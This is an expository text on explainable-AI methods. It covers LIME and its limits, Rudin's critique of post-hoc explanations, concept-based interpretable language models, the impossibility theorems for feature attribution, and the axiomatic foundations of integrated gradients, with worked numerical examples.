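A global surrogate has to be simple enough to read but also match a complicated function everywhere. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) describes how restricting the surrogate to a small region makes it easier to meet both requirements, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. LIME does this by fitting a new simple model for each prediction.

LIME first turns the input into components that can be on or off. For a text, each distinct word is a component. For an image, the components are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, which a standard program finds. These components need not be the features the complex model uses. A text classifier may represent each word by hundreds of numbers that mean nothing to a person, but the explanation can still refer to the words.

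The program then makes thousands of altered copies of the input. For each copy, it randomly chooses how many components to keep and which ones, then deletes the other words or greys out the other patches. It runs the complex model on each copy and records the score.

Copies closer to the original get more weight. Suppose a text contains 16 different words and we use the cosine distance, which is 1 − √(m/16) for a copy that keeps m of them. A copy with nine words is at a distance of 0.25, one with four words at 0.5 and one with a single word at 0.75. With a kernel width of 0.5, their weights are 0.78, 0.37 and 0.11. A smaller width would make the weights fall faster, and the choice of width can change the explanation considerably.

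The program next selects K components using Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. In the last step, it fits the simple model, a weighted linear model, to those K components by least squares. The coefficients of this model are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one optimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

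x is the input, f the complex model and ξ(x) the resulting explanation. G is the set of simple models that LIME may choose from, and g is one of them. "Argmin" means the g for which the expression in brackets is smallest. L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, for example by the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero coefficients. For linear models, L is the weighted sum of squared errors:

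L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum covers all the altered copies. Each copy appears in two forms. z is the copy as the complex model receives it, such as a picture with some grey patches, and z′ is the corresponding list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each component that is on. The simple model is g(z′) = w · z′, which adds up the coefficients w of the components that are on. The weight of each copy comes from an exponential kernel:

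πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the kernel width. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues use the straight-line distance instead of the cosine distance.

The penalty Ω is infinite for any surrogate that uses more than K components, which rules those surrogates out. Finding the best K components would require comparing every possible set of that size, and a text of 200 words has more than 20 quadrillion sets of ten. Lasso makes a good selection without this search, but not necessarily the best one.

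"Why Should I Trust You?" applies LIME to a classifier that sorts messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier labelled 94% of new messages correctly, but for one message LIME gave large coefficients to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". When an image network labelled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", LIME highlighted the fretboard, which looks much the same on both instruments.

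The time needed to explain a prediction depends mainly on how long the complex model takes to make one. Explaining a prediction by one of the 1,000-tree forests took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one by the image network took about ten minutes.

### Fitting a surrogate to the shoe example

For the function min(x1, x2), with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), we can do the fitting by hand. There are two components, one for the left shoe and one for the three right shoes, and four ways to switch them on and off. We give all four combinations the same weight and add an intercept b, a constant that LIME's formula above leaves out:

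g(z₁, z₂) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

Because every combination appears once, least squares sets each coefficient to the average output with that component on minus the average output with it off. With the left shoe on, the outputs are 0 and 1, which average 1/2. With it off, both outputs are 0. So w₁ = 1/2, and w₂ = 1/2 for the same reason. The average of g over the four combinations, b + w₁/2 + w₂/2, must equal the average output, 1/4, so b = 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4.

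| z₁ | z₂ | Output f | Surrogate g | Error f − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The squared errors add up to 4 × 1/16 = 1/4. The squared differences between the outputs and their average add up to 3 × 1/16 + 9/16 = 3/4. R² is therefore 1 − (1/4)/(3/4) = 2/3.

The missing third is the part of the function that depends on having both kinds of shoe together. The errors are positive when the two components are both on or both off and negative otherwise, and no sum of separate effects can produce this pattern. More samples would not help, and no feature is missing. If the surrogate includes the product z₁z₂, it fits all four points exactly, and the separate coefficients fall from 1/2 to 0. A left shoe adds a pair if there are right shoes and nothing otherwise, so the coefficient of 1/2, which is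 the average of these two effects, is wrong in both cases.

In this example, integrated gradients gave all the credit to the left shoe. The surrogate divides the credit equally because it is fitted only to the four combinations, in which the two shoes are interchangeable. Its result also depends on details such as whether it includes an intercept. Without one, each coefficient is 1/3 instead of 1/2.

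Even with the intercept, the coefficients need not add up to the change in the output. They do here, but not if there are three components and the output is 1 only when all three are on. Each coefficient is then 1/4, so they total 3/4, but the output changes by 1. KernelSHAP, a later relative of LIME, uses weights that make the coefficients always add up. The fit also gets worse with more components. When all n components must be on, R² is n/(2ⁿ − 1), which is 3/7 for three components and 4/15 for four.

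Surrogates can miss a similar share of a real model's behavior. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) measured how well several surrogates reproduced complex models' outputs. On credit data, LIME and SHAP, which both give each feature a single number, had R² values between 0.6 and 0.7. A new method that also includes the most important interactions between features reached 0.9. On two datasets with few features, all the methods did well, so adding up separate feature effects is sometimes enough.

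### Choosing a few explanations to represent the model

Reading a separate LIME explanation for each of thousands of inputs would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues proposed submodular pick, which selects a small number of explanations that together cover as many important components as possible. The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read.

The method starts from a table W with one row per input and one column per component. Each entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute value of the coefficient that component j has in the explanation for input i. For texts, the importance of a component is the square root of its column total:

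Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

The value of a selection V, called its coverage, is the total importance of all components that appear in at least one of the selected explanations:

c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ, over every j for which Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V

A component counts only once, however many of the explanations contain it, so the method avoids near-duplicates. Consider a bank with four applicants, and let every non-zero coefficient be 1:

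| Applicant | Income | Debt | Address | Age | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a budget of two, the method first selects A, whose components have a total importance of 3.14. (B would do equally well.) Adding B would then contribute nothing, and adding C would contribute only the address, worth 1. D would contribute 2, so the method selects A and D.

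Finding the best selection of explanations is NP-hard, so the method builds one step by step, each time adding the explanation that increases coverage most. The result is not always the best selection, but its coverage is always at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. This guarantee holds because coverage is submodular, meaning that an explanation never adds more to a large selection than to a smaller one contained in it.

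To test submodular pick, Ribeiro and colleagues trained pairs of random forests on data with ten misleading features added. The two forests in each pair were almost equally accurate on the validation data, but one was at least five percentage points more accurate on the test data. A simulated user saw a few explanations, distrusted any misleading feature that appeared in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick identified the better forest more often than the alternatives, and its advantage over randomly selected explanations was clearest when the user saw few explanations. The simulated user recognised every misleading feature it saw, which real people may not do.

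*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the method needs a LIME explanation for every input before it can select any. At three seconds each, 10,000 texts would take more than eight hours. Ribeiro and colleagues did not work out how to use the method for images, because a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

Submodular pick also does not measure how well the selected explanations predict the model's outputs on other inputs. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) uses this as its selection criterion. It generates several hundred local models and looks for a small set in which at least one model closely reproduces the complex model's output for each input. On many of the twelve datasets tested, five local models predicted outputs for new inputs about as well as all 500, and sometimes better. For a classifier that distinguishes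 quarks from gluons by the sprays of particles they produce, four local models were enough to recover patterns that physicists expect, such as wider sprays from gluons.

On a dataset of people's incomes, *ExplainReduce*'s selections matched or beat those of submodular pick. But a single linear model fitted to the whole dataset predicted the complex model's outputs for new people better than even the full set of local models, although it was accurate enough for only about 60% of the people. For each new person, *ExplainReduce* uses the local model that belongs to the most similar person in the training data, which can be a poor choice.

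In the same work, Seppäläinen and colleagues observed that several local models often reproduce the same prediction almost equally well, so LIME's explanation is often only one of several. A user who sees only that one cannot know that models with different coefficients would have done about as well.

### Testing LIME on models that people can already read

To check the reasons LIME gives as well as its fidelity, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to models simple enough to inspect. They trained logistic regressions, which are linear models that return a probability, and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative. They limited both types to at most ten features for any review, so they knew exactly which words each model had used. They then measured recall, the proportion of those words that appeared in the explanation.

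LIME used 15,000 altered copies of each review to list ten words. Its average recall was over 90% for both types of model and both sets of reviews. Another method, which removed the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changed, did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regressions. Removing one word from a review often doesn't change a tree's prediction, because the word's effect can depend on other words. LIME removes many words at once, so it can detect such words.

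This recall test is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement between outputs, because a surrogate that relied on the wrong words would have failed. But recall does not penalise wrong additions. If a tree had used six words for a review, LIME could have listed those six and four irrelevant ones and still scored 100%. The test also did not check whether the coefficients had the right size, and it used models that hardly need LIME, with words as both the features and the components. Nobody can repeat it on a large neural network, because there is no agreed list of the features such a network uses.

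### Limits that LIME's inventors conceded

The choice of components limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels photographs "retro" if they have a sepia tone. The tone covers the whole picture, so greying out some patches leaves it visible in the others. Some patches would get higher coefficients than others, but the coefficients could not show that the label depends on the sepia tone.

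They also conceded that a linear surrogate may not be faithful if the complex model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They proposed measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. A test on new copies is stricter, since the surrogate was not fitted to them. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses 50,000 artificial inputs within a set distance of the original and reports the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the two models' outputs. A poor result shows that the explanation is unreliable but does not provide a better one.

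A few months after LIME, *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) described another problem. Even if an explanation is accurate near the input, the user cannot tell how far that accuracy extends. A person who learns that low education counted against one applicant may wrongly assume it would count against a very different applicant.

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed replacing the linear model with a rule that states where it applies, called an anchor. For example, a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 almost always answered "no" for those with no education beyond high school, whatever their other features. An anchor is a set of conditions that the input satisfies, and its precision is the probability that the model gives the same answer for other inputs that satisfy them. The program searches for the shortest rule whose precision meets a chosen threshold,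 usually 95%. In simulations on income and hospital data, anchors were more precise than LIME's linear explanations when both covered the same share of the data. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions were favourable, because the models behaved simply over most of the data. Two rules covered 65% of the income data and 81% of the hospital data.

An anchor gives conditions that are enough to keep a prediction. It doesn't show what would change the prediction, so it would be of limited use in the Austrian credit dispute. It also depends on which altered inputs the program tries. For a photograph of a zebra, the program kept a few patches and replaced the rest with parts of random images, and the network still classified the result as a zebra about 95% of the time. The patches did not include four legs or a head, so the network evidently needed neither. But the altered pictures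 looked nothing like real photographs, and the 95% figure applies only to pictures altered in this way.

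## The case against relying on either method

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin responded to LIME's limits by designing a better explanation. Rudin argued instead that when the stakes are high, people should stop explaining complex models and use models they can understand. Her argument, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2019, became the most prominent attack on post-hoc methods.

### Why an explanation has to be wrong somewhere

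If a model is too complicated for people to understand, any explanation they can understand must differ from it for some inputs. As Rudin puts it, "Explanations must be wrong." An explanation that described the model's computation perfectly for every input would be the model, and could replace it. If people could understand that explanation, the model was not too complicated for them in the first place.

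Rudin objects that a surrogate that agrees with the model on 90% of inputs is wrong for one input in ten, so a person who receives an explanation cannot know whether to trust it. This is too pessimistic in one respect, because anyone who can run both models on that person's data can check whether they agree. But the models may agree for different reasons, which is a harder problem.

Rudin's example of a surrogate that predicts re-arrest from race comes from a dispute about COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

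The argument is strongest against global surrogates, because Rudin takes an explanation to be a second model that should replicate most of the first. A local surrogate only has to match the model near the prediction it explains, and its errors elsewhere matter only if somebody applies it to a very different case. For example, a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a linear formula can match it exactly around one applicant. Integrated gradients returns one number per feature for one prediction and isn't meant to replicate the model.

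Rudin argues that heat maps leave out too much. One illustration shows a photograph of a husky with two maps, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. They show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them, and a reader who saw only the map for the correct label would trust it too much. Sundararajan and colleagues avoided this problem when their network mistook a cricket for a mantis, because they compared the maps for both labels.

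Some problems remain even when the explanation is accurate. A judge has to combine a risk score with facts that the model doesn't include. COMPAS scores don't account for the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Calculating a score also requires more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, and even an accurate explanation will then describe a score based on wrong data.

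Rudin also proposes a milder remedy, calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Someone presenting a surrogate tree would then claim only that the model tends to refuse people with certain features. The tree's fidelity can support that claim, however the model reaches its predictions.

### Accuracy and cost

The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate, so a hospital or bank that adopts one will make more mistakes. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, debts and prior arrests. A program called CORELS found the following model for data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

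- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences,

and no arrest otherwise. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

This is good evidence against COMPAS but weaker evidence about machine learning in general. As Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is a fairer test. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but a team that included Rudin submitted a readable additive model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

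Rudin came to this view while working on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by reading their models to find and correct errors in the data, which would have been harder with a black box.

Such results may have a general explanation. A finite dataset often allows many models to predict almost equally well, and Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. Rudin presents this explanation as a theory, not as proof that a readable model exists for every problem.

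Finding that model can be expensive. CORELS looks for the list of rules f that minimises

(share of training examples that f misclassifies) + λ × (number of rules in f)

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Such problems are computationally hard in general, although CORELS solved the Florida one in under a minute. The work also takes experts, whom many organisations don't have. Rudin answers that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

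The commercial obstacle is harder to remove, because a company can't easily charge for a model made of three short rules. Rudin therefore suggests that the law forbid black boxes for certain decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black box with a readable additive model that has one smooth curve per feature. The black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and the additive model 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so the black box ranked 8.3% of such pairs wrongly and the additive model 10%. The difference is small but real, and whether it is acceptable depends on how the errors affect people.

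The same work turned explanations of the black box into predictors and found that they predicted outcomes almost as well as the black box. It concludes that an analyst can keep the black box's accuracy and lose little of what the readable model would have shown. But the test measures how well the explanations predict, and a surrogate can predict well from the wrong features. All the predictors compared were also sums of separate effects, so describing an interaction could not improve an explanation's score.

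*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues, in reply to Rudin, that local explanations can complement an understanding of the whole model, and that even a model's reliance on a confounding variable can teach researchers something if they interpret it properly. This is persuasive for a laboratory, where somebody can test the idea before acting on it, but a defendant at a bail hearing usually has no such opportunity. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports that critics fear post-hoc explanations are mere rationalisations that make users less critical of the model.

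### Reading a readable model

A model can mislead readers even when they can see exactly how it works. Suppose a clinic measures fever with a thermometer whose reading is the patient's excess temperature plus the room's excess warmth. The best model subtracts the room's warmth from the reading, so it gives room warmth a weight of −1. A reader might conclude that warm rooms protect against fever, although the two are unrelated.

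Statisticians call room warmth a suppressor variable. It has no statistical association with the outcome, but the model uses it to remove noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP, a method related to both, for giving weight to such variables. The weight describes the model correctly, since the model does use room warmth. A reader would be wrong to treat it as a fact about fever, and can make the same mistake with the kind of model Rudin prefers.

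Some supposedly readable models have also turned out not to be readable. Many text networks use attention, a set of weights that determine how much information the network takes from each word, and researchers once read these weights as explanations. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) lists later studies that found these explanations unfaithful, and argues that researchers should test the claim that a model is inherently interpretable as they would any other claim.

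### A language model built to explain itself

Language models are the hardest case for Rudin's proposal, because three rules cannot replace one. The most ambitious attempt so far at an inherently interpretable language model is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its training and sets out conditions that an attribution has to meet, of which agreement and validity matter most here.

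Agreement concerns interventions, such as removing a word or switching off an internal variable. Let Δ be the change in the model's score when somebody carries out the intervention, and Δ̂ the change that the attributions alone would lead us to expect. Agreement requires

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for every intervention on a stated list, where ξ is the tolerance. Validity requires that training prepared the model for the altered inputs or internal states that these interventions produce. If it did not, the measured change may reflect only how the model reacts to something strange.

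In the shoe example, min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with an empty shelf as baseline, integrated gradients gives the right shoes an attribution of 0, so we would expect removing them to change nothing. Removing them actually lowers the output from 1 to 0, an error of 1. Completeness guarantees that the attributions add up to the change in output only when all the features are returned to the baseline together.

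Madsen and colleagues instead define a word's attribution as the change in the score when a mask replaces that word. For the shoes, this gives (1, 1), which is right if we remove only one kind of shoe. If we remove both, the attributions predict a fall of 2, but the output falls by 1. Attributions can therefore satisfy agreement for single removals but not for pairs, so a claim of agreement means little unless it specifies which interventions it covers.

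Steerling-8B satisfies validity for masked words because its training texts contained them. It is a diffusion model, which learns to restore masked words, whereas most language models learn to predict the next word. LIME also deletes words, but an ordinary classifier may never have been trained on texts with missing words.

The model also explains its output through concepts, such as "sports" or "formal tone". Guide Labs built a library of over 33,000 concepts and a program that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with them (a token is a word or part of one). Near the end of its computation, the model calculates the score for each possible output token as a sum:

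score = Σ (contribution of each concept) + residual

The model itself computes this sum, so removing one concept's contribution changes the score by exactly that amount, ξ is zero, and nobody has to fit a surrogate afterwards.

The concept module's drawbacks seem moderate. It accounts for 4% of the parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect this share to fall below 1% in the largest models. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training. A cleaner experiment compared models trained with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found a small penalty that stayed fixed as scale increased.

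These are the developer's own results, and they stop well short of the largest commercial models. The whole network isn't readable either, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim it is. We can read how much "sports" contributed to a word, but the layers that classified the text as being about sports are as opaque as those in any other network. The "sports" variable might also carry hidden information about gender, in which case its name would be misleading even though its contribution was correct. So Steerling-8B weakens the argument that interpretability must greatly reduce accuracy, but it offers much less interpretability than Rudin's three rules.

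### A theorem about attributions

Rudin's argument allows that an imperfect explanation could still be a good guide. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, shows that attributions may provide no guidance for some purposes.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average output over the baselines, if there are several). It is linear if, for any model that adds up one function per feature, it can work out each feature's attribution from that feature's function alone.

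Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP gives each feature its Shapley value, which is the feature's average contribution over all the orders in which features can change from their baseline values to their real ones. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients because they are not complete in general.

Suppose a bank's customer wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise her score. She sees only the attributions and has to answer yes or no. Any rule for turning attributions into an answer, including one that involves chance, is a test. Its sensitivity (unrelated to the sensitivity axiom) is the probability that it answers yes when the true answer is yes, and its specificity is the probability that it answers no when the true answer is no. Bilodeau and colleagues evaluate both in the worst case over all the models the bank might be using.

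Somebody who ignores the attributions and says yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. The theorem states that if the class of possible models is rich enough, then for every test based on complete and linear attributions

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

No such test is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same is true of tests for other behaviour near the input, such as whether the model depends on a feature there at all.

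### How the proof works

The problem appears even in a function of one feature. Let f(x) = x² − x, with the input at 0.8 and the baseline at 0. The output is 0 at the baseline and 0.64 − 0.8 = −0.16 at the input, so by completeness the attribution is −0.16. Integrated gradients gets the same number by averaging the gradient, 2x − 1, between the two points. The gradient rises from −1 at the baseline to +0.6 at the input, so its average is −0.2, and −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16.

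The gradient at x = 0.8 is +0.6, so a slightly larger x raises the output, although a reader who sees the negative attribution might expect the opposite. The attribution is negative because the function falls until x = 0.5 and has not climbed back to its starting value by x = 0.8.

Reversing how we read the sign doesn't fix this either. The function h(x) = −0.2x has the same outputs as f at 0 and 0.8, and therefore the same attribution of −0.16, but it decreases everywhere. Nobody can tell from the attribution alone whether the model is f or h.

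The proof generalises this trick. Take any function that rises near the input and leave that part alone. Further away, bend it until its value at the baseline is whatever we like. To obtain an attribution A, we need only set

f(baseline) = f(input) − A

We can do the same with a function that falls near the input, so every attribution is compatible with both behaviours. With several features, linearity lets us treat a sum of such functions one feature at a time.

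Two models can have identical attributions even though the output of one rises and the output of the other falls. A test based only on those attributions has the same probability q of returning "rises" for both models. Its sensitivity is therefore at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q, so the two sum to at most 1.

"Rich enough" means that the class must contain functions that can bend in this way. Neural networks easily can, but linear models can't because they have the same slope everywhere. A linear model's attribution is the slope times the distance from the baseline, so dividing by that distance recovers the slope. Even here, the attribution's sign alone doesn't reveal the slope's sign, because a positive slope gives a negative attribution when the customer's income is below the baseline. With several baselines, the distance is measured from their average.

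### Does this happen in trained networks?

The theorem might describe only contrived models, since nobody trains a network to mislead a reader by changing its behavior away from an input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* therefore also reports experiments with trained networks on two tasks. The tasks were to infer whether changing a feature would improve the prediction and whether the network was sensitive to a feature near the example.

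Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance on both tasks. Plain gradients and LIME did better, but only on simple tabular data. The problem is therefore unlikely to be limited to contrived models.

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, so their weakness on harder data needs a separate explanation. A gradient is exact only for tiny changes. Subtracting 10(x − 0.8)² from f leaves the output at x = 0.8 at −0.16 and the gradient there at +0.6, but changes the output at x = 0.9 to −0.09 − 0.1 = −0.19. The output now falls between 0.8 and 0.9, although the gradient suggests it should rise. On simple tabular data, a network's output may be close to a straight line over the relevant range, and then the gradient is a good guide.

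Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) define when an explanation is informative in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the functions that could be the model and give the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step makes the set less complex, where complexity measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. If the model could be any differentiable function, a gradient is not informative. It rules out many functions, but those that remain can still do almost anything away from the input.

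The result changes if we know more about the model. Suppose we know that the slope of our function changes at a rate of less than 12 per unit of x. Raising x from 0.8 to 0.9 then raises the output by more than

0.6 × 0.1 − ½ × 12 × 0.1² = 0

so the gradient does answer the question. The function that misled us has a rate of 18. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for functions with limited slopes and curvature, and SHAP for decision trees of limited depth. They suggest that a developer could disclose such limits, or certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the applicant. Without something of this kind, they doubt that local explanations can satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act.

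The paper's formal results cover SHAP, anchors, counterfactual explanations and gradients at a single point. It describes integrated gradients and LIME as related to the gradient, but integrated gradients uses the gradients along a whole path from a baseline to the input, so a proof about the gradient at one point does not automatically apply to it.

### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees. It doesn't prove that every attribution misleads, and a test could still work well on the networks people actually train. The experiments weaken this defence for integrated gradients and SHAP, at least on those two tasks. But someone who knows that a particular model is nearly linear between the baseline and the input has good reason to trust its attributions, because the proof requires a nonlinear function.

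A defender can also object that the theorem tests attributions for something they were never meant to show. The number −0.16 correctly gives the change in output as x went from 0 to 0.8, but it was not meant to predict what happens if x goes up a little. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) makes the same distinction. Attributions distribute an output among the features, while counterfactual explanations identify what would have to change in the input to change the outcome. The two are equivalent only under extra conditions.

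I find no fault in this reply as logic, but it gives up much of what people want from the method.

A refused customer usually wants to know what to do next, and the Austrian court case depended on how far different data would have led to a different result. Completeness gives the change in the model's output only for the case where all the customer's data are replaced with the baseline's at once.

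*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that analysts should report a method's assumptions together with the heat map, because every method of dividing up a prediction depends on assumptions about references, paths or altered inputs. A reader who knows that −0.16 comes from comparing 0.8 with 0 is less likely to mistake it for a slope.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result that applies even to very simple functions in which a single group of features works together, as the two kinds of shoe do. It proposes giving attributions to groups of features instead of single ones. It also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, but they do propose an alternative.

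### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then querying the model about it. For example, to check whether raising x from 0.8 to 0.9 increases x² − x, we can evaluate the function at both points. The outputs are −0.16 and −0.09, so it does. The customer's bank could likewise raise her income by €1,000 in the input, run the model again and tell her the new score.

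The theorem doesn't apply to querying the model near the input, because the queries measure the outputs there. Changing the function far from the input can produce any attribution, but it can't change those outputs.

A question about a whole neighbourhood takes more queries. Suppose the customer wants to know whether any small change to her data would lower her score, and the score falls in 5% of the neighbourhood. One random query has a 0.95 probability of missing this, and n independent queries all miss it with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is just under 5% for 59 queries. That number of queries is comparable to the 20 to 300 gradient calculations that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for integrated gradients, and the customer gets an answer to her own question. The queries could still miss a behaviour confined to a much smaller part of the neighbourhood.

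Rudin would not be satisfied with counterfactual explanations for high-stakes decisions. Telling an applicant that $1,000 less debt would have secured the loan does not help an official who has to weigh facts outside the database. The changes to the inputs also have to be realistic.

Direct querying is also limited because somebody must know what to ask. A query could have confirmed in seconds that the question classifier relied on the name "charles", but few people would have thought to try that name before seeing it in an attribution.

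## Whether the axioms pick out a single method

For one left shoe and three right ones, integrated gradients gives the left shoe all the credit, while the surrogate with an intercept splits it equally. If only one method satisfied a set of reasonable axioms, we would know which division to accept. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed in 2017 that integrated gradients was that method. They first narrowed the choice to a family called path methods, then argued for the straight-line path among them. Later authors found gaps in both parts of the argument.

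### Path methods

A path method works like integrated gradients but may take any route from the baseline to the input. If γ(t) is the position at time t, with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, feature i receives

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which the feature is changing. A feature earns credit only while it is moving, and only as far as the output responds to it. On a straight line the speed is constant, and the formula becomes the one for integrated gradients.

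Completeness holds for every such path, but the division depends on the route. For min(x1, x2), we can stock the shelf in several ways:

| Route from (0, 0) to (1, 3) | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left shoe first, then the right shoes | 0 | 1 |
| Right shoes first, then the left shoe | 1 | 0 |
| Both together in proportion (integrated gradients) | 1 | 0 |

If the left shoe goes on the shelf first, the output stays at zero until the right shoes arrive, and they get the credit.

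### The argument of 2017

Citing a theorem that Eric Friedman published in a game theory journal in 2004, Sundararajan and colleagues stated that only path methods satisfy all four of these axioms: implementation invariance, completeness, dummy (no credit for a feature the function ignores) and linearity. Linearity requires that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models, aF + bG, be the same weighted sum of the attributions for F and for G. For example, if a bank averages the scores of two networks, it should be able to average their attributions too.

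"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses symmetry to choose the straight-line path from the baseline to the input. Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output. If they also have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, the symmetry axiom requires equal attributions. For example, if a model counts pairs of shoes, the numbers of left and right shoes are symmetric features, but the axiom does not apply to an input of one left shoe and three right shoes.

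Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, use the example of F = x1 × x2 with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). When the path is drawn in a square, the attribution of x1 is the area under it and the attribution of x2 is the area above it. The curve x2 = x1² gives them 1/3 and 2/3, although they are interchangeable in this example. The straight line gives each 1/2. A path that goes to both sides of the diagonal can also give equal areas, but its attributions become unequal if we pick another symmetric function that is flat except where one feature is ahead.

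### Two gaps

Friedman's theorem is about sharing costs. F is the cost of meeting everybody's demands, so it never falls when somebody demands more, and nobody's share is negative. A network's output, however, can fall when an input increases, and its attributions can be negative. Sundararajan and colleagues gave no separate proof for this case, and Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, showed that the theorem does not carry over to networks.

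Their counterexample again uses F = x1 × x2, but with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path takes a detour, raising x2 to 1, then raising x1 to 1, then lowering x2 back to 0. The output stays at 0 during the first move, rises to 1 during the second, and falls back to 0 during the third, so the attributions are 1 for x1 and −1 for x2. This method satisfies all four axioms, yet x2 gets a nonzero attribution only because of the detour.

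Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, on which no feature's value reverses direction, and averages of such paths. A monotone path would keep x2 at 0 and give it no attribution. So the four axioms allow methods that the theorem excludes. The counterexample is still a path method, and Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether a method that isn't a path method could also satisfy the axioms. They found the same mistake in two other uniqueness proofs, both from 2020.

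They repaired the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no attribution may be negative if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output. This rules out the detour, because x1 × x2 never falls as either feature rises from 0 to 1. For smooth functions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is a monotone path method or an average of several. The result extends, with some technical conditions, to networks with ReLUs.

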